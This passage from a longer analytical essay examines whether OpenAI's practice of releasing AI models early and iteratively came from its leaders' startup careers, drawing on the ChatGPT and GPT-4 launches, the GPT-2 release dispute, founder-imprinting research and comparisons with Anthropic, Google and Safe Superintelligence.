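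He did not expect many people to want it. About 200 testers had used ChatGPT before its release, and OpenAI had to pay them. He said the signs of demand were visible only to someone who looked closely. The staff were also poor judges of demand, because whenever OpenAI has a new model they see only flaws in the old one. The company called the launch a "low-key research preview". Demand then broke one system after another. The login system became a major bottleneck, and engineers hurried to move more efficient code from the research side into the product.

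ChatGPT's release followed the launch-early rule almost exactly. The team released a limited product that it thought little of, and learned from the public what neither its staff nor its paid testers could have told it. OpenAI also met Hoffman's standard for launching early enough, which is that founders should be embarrassed by their first version.

The launch also gives some evidence on whether a few hundred testers could teach OpenAI as much as a wide release. Testing ChatGPT with 200 people did not reveal how much demand there would be. It may have been no better at revealing safety problems, but Brockman's story is not evidence of that, because the lessons he recalls are about demand and computing.

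Brockman was speaking almost four years later and only about his own reasoning. His colleagues may have cared more about safety feedback, and OpenAI did ask for some at the launch. But if OpenAI's president saw ChatGPT mainly as a trial run for the servers, the doctrine describes the launch better than it explains why it happened.

### What the board knew

OpenAI's board apparently had no part in the decision to launch ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance. The South China Morning Post quoted her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

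Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied in a statement to the podcast that cited an independent review of the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, a decision Toner had supported and OpenAI reversed within days. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Taylor said the review found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the basis for the decision. Toner could still be right about the launch even if the directors dismissed Altman for other reasons.

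Taylor and a fellow director, Larry Summers, addressed the issue more directly in a separate reply to Toner and another former director. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. By that account, the launch put a new interface on an existing model, and managers might reasonably have thought it too minor to report.

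Toner repeated her account in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. According to the Daily Journal, she said she was used to the board not being informed about things. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*. But she agrees with Toner on this point, and neither reply from OpenAI's later directors contradicts them.

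The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict is not a finding about who told the directors what in 2022.

If Toner is right, the launch was a poor example of staged release. OpenAI's managers may have made the necessary check between steps, but the directors, whose job was to oversee them, could not have checked a launch they had not heard about.

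### Seven months with GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT with little ceremony, it was withholding a much stronger model, GPT-4. Accounts differ on how long it did so. Brockman called it a six-month delay in the Stratechery interview, but he also said that GPT-4 had finished training in "August or so" of 2022. Altman said about eight months in his conversation at Stripe's conference.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the date of a thread later reposted in Schmidt's blog post *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023). If training ended in August, the wait was between 195 and 225 days, or 6.4 to 7.4 months. Altman's figure would be exactly right if training ended in mid-July, and Brockman's six months if it ended in mid-September. Seven months is the best estimate, and both men were probably rounding from memory.

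OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months, which a company following the startup rule would not normally do with its best product. But the delay fits iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the weaker ChatGPT first. The public could use ChatGPT for the last three and a half of those months while OpenAI kept working on GPT-4.

The delay was also nearly as long as the one for GPT-2, although OpenAI now presents its caution over GPT-2 as an approach it no longer takes. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 at the start of the delay, and outsiders spent the next nine months studying it, arguing about it and building detectors. But in 2022, Altman said, almost no one outside the company knew that GPT-4 existed. OpenAI could use the time for testing, but outsiders could not use it to prepare for GPT-4 in particular, though ChatGPT gave them some idea of what was coming.

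OpenAI had also reversed what it kept secret. With GPT-2, it published the model's size and described the training data, and by the end of 2019 it had released the weights as well. With GPT-4, it sold access to the model but would not disclose its size, its training data or how it was built. Schmidt drew attention to OpenAI's two reasons for this, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. The GPT-2 announcement quoted that passage, which did not mention competition.

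### The dispute over GPT-2

In a March 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly and that practising was the only way to prepare.

Miles Brundage objected within a week. He had helped write both the February announcement and the May update, and later led OpenAI's policy research. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he liked most of the post. But he said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also denied that any of the caution rested on a belief in sudden progress.

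The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI wrote about GPT-2 in February, May, August and November of that year, and none of those posts mentioned a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI was worried about what people might do with GPT-2 or a slightly better model. If anything, it expected gradual progress. In February it called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of an earlier model and expected performance to keep improving with more computing power and data. In August it wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Some staff may have privately expected a sudden jump, but OpenAI offered no evidence of this in 2025.

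OpenAI has a stronger argument when it describes the GPT-2 release as practice. It called the decision an experiment from the start and hoped it would serve as a case study. By November, larger models were already public, so withholding GPT-2 could have protected very few people, and OpenAI said it was continuing for the sake of "developers of future powerful models". That was more caution than GPT-2 required. But a developer can practise equally well for a series of gradually stronger models or for a single leap, so this argument still does not support OpenAI's account of its motive.

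Brundage also overstates his case a little. OpenAI did not announce a staged release in February 2019, and most of what it reported learning came from research partners, not ordinary users. It is fair to say that the GPT-2 release "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, but "100% consistent" is too strong. Altman has since moved partly towards Brundage's view, crediting the GPT-2 episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

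It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. Brundage accepted that, in hindsight, releasing GPT-2 all at once would probably have been fine, but asked what evidence there was of that beforehand. There was very little in February 2019. A harmless outcome is also weak evidence that the caution was excessive, because OpenAI released the model in steps and could not see how most people were using it.

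His most serious charge is that the passage seemed to set a burden of proof for future decisions, under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and developers otherwise just keep shipping. OpenAI stated no such rule. In the same post it promised to act before risks fully materialise, and it had recently held GPT-4 back for seven months. It had also shifted the burden of proof in favour of release during 2019. In February it withheld GPT-2 because of misuse it expected but had not observed, and by August it planned to release the full version unless something went wrong. That shift was reasonable because OpenAI had evidence from the earlier stages by then.

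The charge still has some force. GPT-2 is the clearest case of OpenAI withholding a model because of foreseeable misuse that no one had yet seen. If the company now regards that decision as a mistake caused by an outdated theory, employees who want to withhold a future model on similar grounds lose their best precedent. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. The GPT-2 stages nearly met his condition, with three modest increases in size in nine months, but the next model was more than 100 times larger.

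## What did OpenAI's leaders bring from their earlier careers?

Before OpenAI, Altman had spent almost his whole working life in or near YC, and Brockman had helped build the payments company Stripe. OpenAI later hired product managers who had worked at Facebook, Instagram and Dropbox. People with these backgrounds might well release AI systems early because they had always worked that way. But the similarity between their earlier work and OpenAI's release policy doesn't prove that one influenced the other, particularly in Silicon Valley, where nearly everyone has heard the advice to launch early.

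### How founders leave marks on a firm

Organisational researchers use the term "founder imprinting" for the lasting effect of founders' early choices and past experience on a firm. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, *Social Structure and Organizations*. Stinchcombe noticed that industries which began in different periods still employed people differently long afterwards. Farming and retail, which took shape before factories, still relied on family labour in the 20th century, while newer industries had more clerks and professionals. He thought organisations adopt the methods available when they start and then tend to keep them.

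In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik set a stricter test for imprinting, which requires an organisation to take on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keep them after the surroundings have changed considerably. They argue that a firm can go through further sensitive periods after its founding, and that individuals can also carry imprints from an early job into later ones.

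In a Stanford study that began in the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan, Diane Burton and their colleagues asked the founders of nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups how they had first meant to attract, choose and manage staff. Years later, firms whose founders had wanted formal rules and job descriptions had more managers and administrators than firms whose founders had relied on loyalty and shared values. Firms that changed their original employment model lost more employees, especially long-serving ones.

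The Stanford team measured how firms employed people. Its results make it plausible that Altman and Brockman had a lasting influence on OpenAI, but are not evidence about iterative deployment, because the team did not measure how soon firms launched products.

The team could also compare many firms, which is impossible when the question is only about OpenAI. If a leader brought a practice from an earlier job, OpenAI should have adopted it when that leader had the power to decide, and it should resemble the old practice in ways that commercial pressure alone would not explain. The best evidence is a leader's own statement that an earlier job shaped a decision, although people do invent tidy reasons for old decisions. A colleague's report is weaker, and an inference from similarity is weaker still.

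### Altman's two sets of advice

Altman's first company, Loopt, let people share their location with friends by phone. In an interview with Hoffman that Y Combinator (2018) published, he said that Loopt was the first company YC funded and that it would have stayed a student project without YC, because he had already accepted a summer job at Goldman Sachs. He ran Loopt for seven years, sold it, then tried investing and disliked not being directly involved. He became president of YC in 2014.

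Altman told Hoffman that he wished he had understood risk better when he started, because "most things are not nearly as risky as they seem". This is sensible advice for students, who risk mainly their own time. A student whose startup fails is two years older and still has no money or reputation. Altman reasoned similarly about YC when critics said his plans would ruin it. If he took the same attitude to OpenAI, it could have affected safety more than any rule about launch dates, because the people exposed to the risk would no longer be the ones who chose it. That he did so is only an inference, and what he wrote about AI at the time suggests otherwise.

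Altman (2015) collected his advice for people new to startups in *Startup Playbook*, which YC published on 6 November 2015, five weeks before OpenAI was announced. He told founders to build a "product improvement engine" by watching people use the product, fixing the weak parts and starting again. He thought companies that repeat this cycle faster usually turn out better, and noted that improving a product by 5% every week would compound to make it more than 12 times as good after a year. Altman also warned against planning too far ahead or saving everything for one big public release. He advised founders to think only about problems they would meet at ten times their current size because, he said, far more startups die while debating how to cope with massive scale than from neglecting the question.

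Earlier that year, by contrast, Altman had written in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the sequel, reprinted with the first post on the forum page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he asked governments to regulate the technology and wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Because a bug could be disastrous, he suggested that beyond a certain point developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of their code, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. He doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidents. He thought the danger was probably decades away, but wanted intensive research on safeguards to begin immediately.

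Altman was therefore telling startups not to look too far ahead while telling governments and AI developers to prepare decades in advance. He didn't propose releasing weak systems to learn from their users in either post. He was YC's president and was already thinking hard about AI safety, so if his years at YC had been enough to lead him to iterative deployment, he could have suggested it here. Ralston, one of the people he thanked for reading drafts, later told founders to launch right away.

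Altman also wrote that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", or be so gradual that people would barely notice. This gives a little support to OpenAI's later claim that it used to expect a sudden jump to AGI, although he was writing four years before GPT-2 and left both possibilities open. His uncertainty also suggests another origin for the doctrine. Altman already knew in 2015 how startups learn from users, but he may have applied that method to AI only after he became convinced that progress would be continuous. If so, that change of mind mattered more than his time at YC.

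Sam Altman could be enthusiastic about startups and worried about AI at the same time. In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Galef (2015) reports that he told a conference AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. He also said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, which suggests his worry was serious even though the first remark sounds like a joke.

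### Years without a product

OpenAI then spent years breaking the launch-early rule. *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Altman telling an audience at Stripe that "OpenAI went against all of the YC advice." He said the company took four and a half years to launch a product, would need more capital than any startup in Silicon Valley's history, and built a technology without knowing who would use it. The same week, he tweeted that ChatGPT had no social features and required people to sign up before trying it, and that he was "seriously questioning" the years of advice he had given startups.

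The long wait for a product is strong evidence against the idea that Altman simply carried YC's habit of launching early over to OpenAI. The tweet is weaker evidence because it was about how products spread, not when to launch them. Altman had also pushed YC to fund companies beyond software, in nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and synthetic biology, where founders expect to wait a long time for a first product. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, he said he had looked for AGI projects that YC could fund, and that OpenAI began as one of six YC research projects. In 2015, he may have brought YC's willingness to back long shots to OpenAI more than its habit of launching early.

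Early OpenAI hardly resembled a startup. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), a recorded talk, Altman remembered about 14 people sitting around whiteboards, trying to work out what to do. They had a strong sense of direction but no real plan of action, and they were training AI systems to play video games. He told Stratechery that the plan was to publish research papers.

In May 2026 Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit that people in a research lab need "psychological safety and long periods of time to pursue an idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He said that constantly having to show results under threat of being fired did not work for the kind of research OpenAI went on to do. Altman was defending his own record, but his description fits OpenAI's long wait for a product. It is also nearly the opposite of his advice in the *Playbook* that founders set aggressive goals, review them every month and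 keep up a "drumbeat" of progress.

By Marquis and Tilcsik's definition, OpenAI's founders did not imprint the launch-early rule on the organization when they set it up as a research laboratory in 2015. If the rule came from YC, it came later, when the laboratory was turning into a company.

### From laboratory to company

Altman's clearest statement about YC's influence concerns the GPT-3 API. By 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3 and needed much more money to build its successor, but its staff could not think of a product. Altman told the Sequoia Capital audience he had noticed that offering an API "usually works somehow on the upside", which he said was true of "many, many YC companies". OpenAI therefore sold access to the model and hoped somebody else would find something to build with it. Altman added that not much had happened after OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, and that making a thing much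 easier to use usually brings a huge benefit.

He did not mention safety as a reason for choosing the API, but he was speaking to founders at an investment firm's event and may have left it out. His colleagues may also have had other reasons. The choice still mattered a great deal for safety, because iterative deployment depends on the control that the API gave OpenAI. A business lesson from YC may therefore have given OpenAI the means to correct its mistakes before it had a doctrine for doing so.

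OpenAI also learned what to build by releasing the API, much as Graham thought startups should learn from a launch. Altman could remember customers building only one kind of real business on GPT-3, copywriting. But people loved talking to the model in the Playground, a page for trying it out, even though it was terrible at conversation. This convinced OpenAI that it should build a chatbot.

Altman told Stratechery that he then released ChatGPT despite his colleagues' doubts. OpenAI had planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4, and most of the staff expected a version built on the older GPT-3.5 to flop. Altman wanted to release the chat interface and GPT-4 separately, and in the end he said, "Let's do it". He thought that if people met both at once, it would feel as though a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse so well that people cannot tell it from a human.

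Brockman's reason for the same launch was to test the servers. Altman's is closer to the *Playbook*'s warning against one big public release, but it is equally close to OpenAI's stated aim of giving society time to adapt. He didn't say which he had in mind, and the launch isn't evidence for one over the other, since either would have led him to the same decision.

Altman credited his earlier career with helping him through the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Each day a surge of users broke the servers, and each night the numbers fell and his colleagues concluded that the craze was over. By the fifth day, Altman knew it was not. He had "coached a lot of other people through it", and had watched Reddit, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe grow in the same way. When the interviewer doubted that he had seen anything like ChatGPT before, he conceded that he might not have seen growth on that scale. This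 experience helped him run a company under strain, but he could not have learned from it whether a release was safe.

### Brockman, Hoffman and the product managers

Brockman became Stripe's chief technology officer and left in 2015. In his 2026 interview with Stratechery, he said the core skill that transferred to OpenAI was understanding an unfamiliar field deeply and giving other people a simple way to use it. At Stripe that field was card payments, which ran on a message format from the 1980s. That skill helps explain why OpenAI offered an API, but it has little to do with releasing systems to make them safer.

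Brockman also fondly remembered a 24-hour sprint in which Stripe's staff built a connection to the card networks that should have taken nine months. Missing the date by a day would have delayed them another month, and "as a startup, every day matters". He didn't apply this lesson to AI. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, suggested that OpenAI's philosophy was to get things out into the world and react to what happens, and called Brockman a vocal proponent of it, but Brockman replied by talking about how much the company had changed.

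Brockman was also interested in AI safety early on, while he was at Stripe. He ran a weekly reading group there on the long-term future of AI and what it would mean to get it right. Like Altman, he brought a startup's working habits to OpenAI, along with a worry about AI that did not come from his startup experience.

Hoffman has made the broadest case for iterative deployment. In *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, he argues for it as a general way to develop AI. He compares AI with the car, which became safer as makers and governments learned from decades of driving. He also argues that short product cycles improve safety because developers can fix faults sooner. The comparison with cars is fair for failures that, like crashes, are terrible for the people involved but leave everyone else able to learn from them.

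The book is poor evidence that Hoffman influenced OpenAI. He published it more than two years after OpenAI began using the term, so he may well have taken the idea from the company. He was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT, and left in March 2023. But if Toner is right that nobody told the directors in advance, he had no part in the decision to launch. He may have influenced Altman informally, since the two men were friends.

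The product managers had more conventional technology careers. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, came from Dropbox and Instacart. Kevin Weil had worked at Twitter and Instagram before he became chief product officer in 2024. Fidji Simo had run Facebook's main app and then Instacart before she took charge of OpenAI's applications in 2025.

Turley argued on *Lenny's Podcast* in 2025 that a team can't know what to polish in an AI product until people are using it, which is almost exactly Graham's reasoning. On the same podcast that year, Weil described iterative deployment as a philosophy OpenAI already had, in which the company and society learn about the models together. Weil and Simo joined after OpenAI had named this philosophy, so they may have strengthened it but did not originate it.

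### What insiders say about the culture

The most direct description of startup habits inside OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the YC company Segment and worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until the following summer. *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes a "strong bias to action", with small groups starting projects without asking permission. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. A team of about 17 people then built the product in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight on most nights, and French-Owen wrote that it reminded him of "being back at YC".

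French-Owen, a former YC founder, may have been quick to see YC's influence elsewhere, and he mostly saw the product side of OpenAI. But he also noticed that startup habits could arrive through hiring, independently of the founders. OpenAI had hired many engineers from Meta, Facebook's parent company, and he thought it resembled early Meta in its desire to move quickly. It grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year after he joined, by which time he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. So many new employees could have changed the culture regardless of Altman's background.

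The table grades the main claims about what people carried over from their earlier careers.

| Possible inheritance | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Offering GPT-3 through an API, from YC | Altman cites the experience of YC companies | Stated by the person |
| Handling ChatGPT's sudden growth, from YC | Altman says he had coached other founders through it | Stated by the person |
| Mastering a field and making it simple to use, from Stripe | Brockman calls it the core skill that transferred | Stated by the person |
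| Building products at great speed, from YC and Meta | French-Owen recognised the pace and noted the hiring | Reported by others |
| Launching ChatGPT before GPT-4, from YC | Altman explains the choice without mentioning YC | Inferred |
| Iterative deployment, from Hoffman | He held similar views and sat on the board | Inferred |
| Iterative deployment as a safety method, from YC | The reasoning is similar | Inferred |

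The link between Y Combinator and OpenAI's iterative deployment matters most, but it has some of the weakest support. When Altman explains where iterative deployment came from, he credits the GPT-2 release and doesn't mention Y Combinator.

French-Owen's account also fits the idea that OpenAI's earliest culture was that of a laboratory. He wrote that it "started like Los Alamos", the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and then produced a hugely popular consumer app by accident. He thought that the longer people had worked at OpenAI, the more likely they were to see it as a research lab or a non-profit.

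French-Owen found more safety work than he thought outsiders would guess, much of it unpublished. Most of it dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to make biological weapons, and less of it with AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. A company that learns from its users might end up with this balance, because users can reveal abuse and self-harm but little about dangers that do not exist yet. That explanation is not from French-Owen, who attributed the focus only to the nature of OpenAI.

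Some safety researchers described the culture much more harshly. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company's governance team in April, said in June that OpenAI and others had bought into the startup approach of "move fast and break things", which he called "the opposite of what is needed for technology this powerful and this poorly understood".

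Kokotajlo was describing how OpenAI behaved, and did not say that it learned this from YC. He also thought the company had become less willing to accept outside limits. Fortune (2024) reported that he was disappointed, but not surprised, when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put guardrails on the most powerful models. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because such rules should be federal. Altman's early views on regulation have lasted only in part. He called for government regulation in 2015, and in 2025 he told Stratechery that he still favoured safety testing for the most advanced models but increasingly thought most of the world disagreed.

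In sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a tense meeting Musk held with 50 to 60 employees in February 2018, according to The American Bazaar (2026). KTVU reported an OpenAI employee's testimony that Musk called him a "jackass" when challenged over AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who joined in 2021, testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" at the time. She left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, which worked on preparing for AGI. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the court also heard that the push to sell products had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety.

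The departures of people like Campbell resemble what the Stanford researchers found when firms abandoned their original model. Some people who joined a laboratory might be expected to leave when it becomes a consumer company. But Campbell and the others may have left for other reasons. French-Owen attributed about 70% of the departures among OpenAI's leaders to growth so fast that their jobs had changed drastically.

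Other testimony concerned Altman's honesty, but we can learn little from it about YC's influence, because a chief executive can mislead a board about a slow launch as easily as about a fast one. Tasha McCauley, a former director, said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, and had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied fostering such a culture. If McCauley and Sutskever are right, the board could not properly check decisions about safety, which would be a serious problem under any release policy.

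Not all of OpenAI's leaders come from startups or talk like founders. In the *Playbook*, Altman had given founders a "prime directive" of "Never lose momentum". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, is by contrast a researcher who joined in 2017. In September 2026 he wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", according to The Star's *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* (2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers agreed on shared safety standards.

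## Would OpenAI have released early under other leaders?

Altman and Brockman brought startup habits to OpenAI, but anyone in their place would have faced the same pressures. OpenAI needed money for computing power, took investment from Microsoft and had competitors. Its leaders may also have sincerely believed that AI improves gradually. If startup experience mattered most, OpenAI should have released sooner than firms under similar pressure whose leaders came from research.

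| Explanation | What it predicts that the startup explanation does not |
|---|---|
| Need for revenue | OpenAI starts selling when its training costs outgrow its funds, and AI firms run by researchers do the same |
| Microsoft partnership | OpenAI changes how it releases models after the 2019 deal, in ways that suit Microsoft |
| Competition | Firms release soon after a rival does, and test for less time as rivals catch up, even if their leaders stay the same |
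| Belief in gradual progress | OpenAI slows down when it sees more danger, even at a commercial cost, and people who share the belief favour gradual release whatever their careers |

### Money and Microsoft

OpenAI needed money years before it had anything to sell. In 2017, as Elon Musk was withdrawing from the organisation, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever devised a "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* (龙), a Chinese-language summary of Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic, attributes this to five people who knew about the plan. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Either way, its leaders sought money from governments, and then from Microsoft, before seeking customers.

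The GPT-3 API fits the revenue explanation well. Altman's account starts with the money OpenAI needed to build the next model, and his experience at YC only suggested what form the product should take. A chief executive with a research background would have faced the same costs and would probably have sold something. ChatGPT fits much less well, because most of OpenAI's staff expected it to flop, and a company that urgently needs revenue doesn't usually rely on a product it expects to fail.

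Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI still published the full GPT-2 model that November, but it later sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the weights. An investor has good reason to want a model kept private and access to it sold, but no special reason to want it released early and unfinished.

Roose's sources describe a dispute over a different part of the deal. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer project came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted to make sure Microsoft could not veto a takeover of OpenAI, the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. A veto would have made it harder for OpenAI to drop out of a race, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI launched a chatbot in 2022.

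### Anthropic's founders

Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is the most useful comparison because its founders had worked on the same models at OpenAI but came mainly from research. Amodei has a doctorate in physics and was OpenAI's vice president for research. He and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

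Amodei has given trust, rather than the speed of OpenAI's model releases, as the reason they left. "It all comes down to trust," he told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, but he declined to say whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. Someone who spoke with him at the time said that he distrusted Altman and Brockman. Roose's sources say he also disliked their decision to commercialise OpenAI. That is closer to a complaint about releases, though a company can commercialise its work slowly.

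Some of Anthropic's founders had worked on the GPT-2 release. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company recorded among its co-founders, they remember it as when they first started working together, and one calls it a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing". Altman credits the same release with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. If he is right, the doctrine came partly from researchers who soon left OpenAI, which complicates the startup explanation.

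Anthropic then had the chance to launch a chatbot before OpenAI. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei told Perrigo that he did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thinks Anthropic's decision to wait probably cost it billions of dollars. Amodei said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

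This is good evidence that leaders matter, since two firms with capable chatbots made opposite decisions in the same year. But the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because OpenAI too was withholding its best model, GPT-4, and launched a chatbot built on an older one. Anthropic also had less need for customers at the time. It had only about 50 employees, and in April it had raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

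FTX collapsed in November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic*). By the time Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023, after months of trials with partners such as Notion and DuckDuckGo, it had lost its main backer and faced a hugely popular rival. The revenue and competition explanations both predict a release at about that time, so the timing can't show which is right. Anthropic's stated reason was that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That fits Amodei's worry about starting a race, because releasing a model that is no longer far ahead gives rivals less reason to hurry.

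Anthropic's later history counts against the idea that frequent releases require a startup background. By March 2024 it had launched three generations of Claude. The third, which cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, was by some measures the most capable system available to the public. Amodei told Perrigo that he expected models trained that year to cost about $1 billion, and the next generation perhaps $10 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Any leader of a company with these costs would have to sell products.

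Anthropic also released models frequently, but it didn't rely on the premise that AI progress is continuous. It wrote in 2023 that large models differ in kind from small ones and can undergo "sudden, unpredictable changes". Belief in gradual progress may have mattered at OpenAI, but a company evidently doesn't need it to release models frequently.

Anthropic's founders shared OpenAI's enthusiasm for iteration, and they justified it by how science works. They argued that researchers need close contact with what they study, and that nobody can plan far in advance how to find and fix safety problems. But most of their evidence came from training and testing models inside the company. That evidence justifies building powerful models, but not selling them to the public. Researchers could therefore have reached much of OpenAI's argument without Y Combinator's influence. The idea that feedback should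 come from the public is more likely to have come from startup experience.

### Google's late entry

Google had a comparable chatbot before ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but offered the public only limited trials. It opened its chatbot Bard to users in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Google was making enormous profits from search in both years, and Sundar Pichai was chief executive throughout, so neither a sudden need for revenue nor a change of leader can explain the timing. The main change was that a rival had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Of all the comparisons, this one most clearly supports the idea that other firms followed OpenAI because of competition.

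Google's reasons for waiting are less clear. Pichai had made his name managing products such as the Chrome browser, so a researcher's caution doesn't explain the delay. Google also had more to lose than OpenAI. A chatbot could damage Google's reputation by making things up, or draw people away from its search ads by answering questions well. A startup founder in charge of Google might have waited for the same reasons.

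### Sutskever changes his mind

Sutskever, a researcher who helped start the boom in neural networks, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. That year he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence with no products along the way. The Decoder reported that it had raised $3 billion. SSI shows that a firm can put off the need for revenue, at least for a while, if its investors are patient enough.

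In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether the straight shot was still the plan. "Maybe," he replied. He still saw merit in it, because companies that sell products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change the plan if superintelligence took a long time to build, and he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

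Later in the interview he went further, saying, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He had changed his mind over the previous year, but he hedged about whether this would affect SSI's plans. He also said even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the only question was what to release first.

His main reason was that most people, including most of those who work on powerful AI, find it very hard to imagine, and that reading an essay about it is no substitute for seeing it. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. This reasoning closely matches OpenAI's aim of giving society time to adapt, which is not part of the launch-early rule.

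Patel also raised the other half of OpenAI's case with Sutskever. He argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever did not respond to the comparison. He did say that deployment would involve a period of trial and error, but he meant that the AI would be learning its job, as a new employee does, not that developers would be learning how to make it safe.

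Sutskever's change of mind shows that a career researcher can come to favour gradual release while running a company with no products to defend. This supports sincere belief as an explanation. However, he had spent more than eight years at OpenAI, so the idea was not new to him.

### Evidence of belief at OpenAI

One way to test whether OpenAI's leaders mean what they say is to look for decisions that put the company at a disadvantage. Postponing its largest training run in 2026 was one such decision, and OpenAI used smaller runs in the meantime to study its models' behavior and check its safeguards. The need for revenue gives no reason to expect this delay, and neither does competition unless rivals were also slowing down. The delay fits a sincere belief that developers should learn from smaller steps before taking larger ones.

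Altman also defends wide access for reasons that have little to do with continuity. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He also said that leaving the technology to a single lab would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

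But a sincere belief may still have commercial causes. People whose company makes money by releasing models will find it easier than most to believe that releasing them is safe, and they may never notice the influence.

### Shorter safety tests

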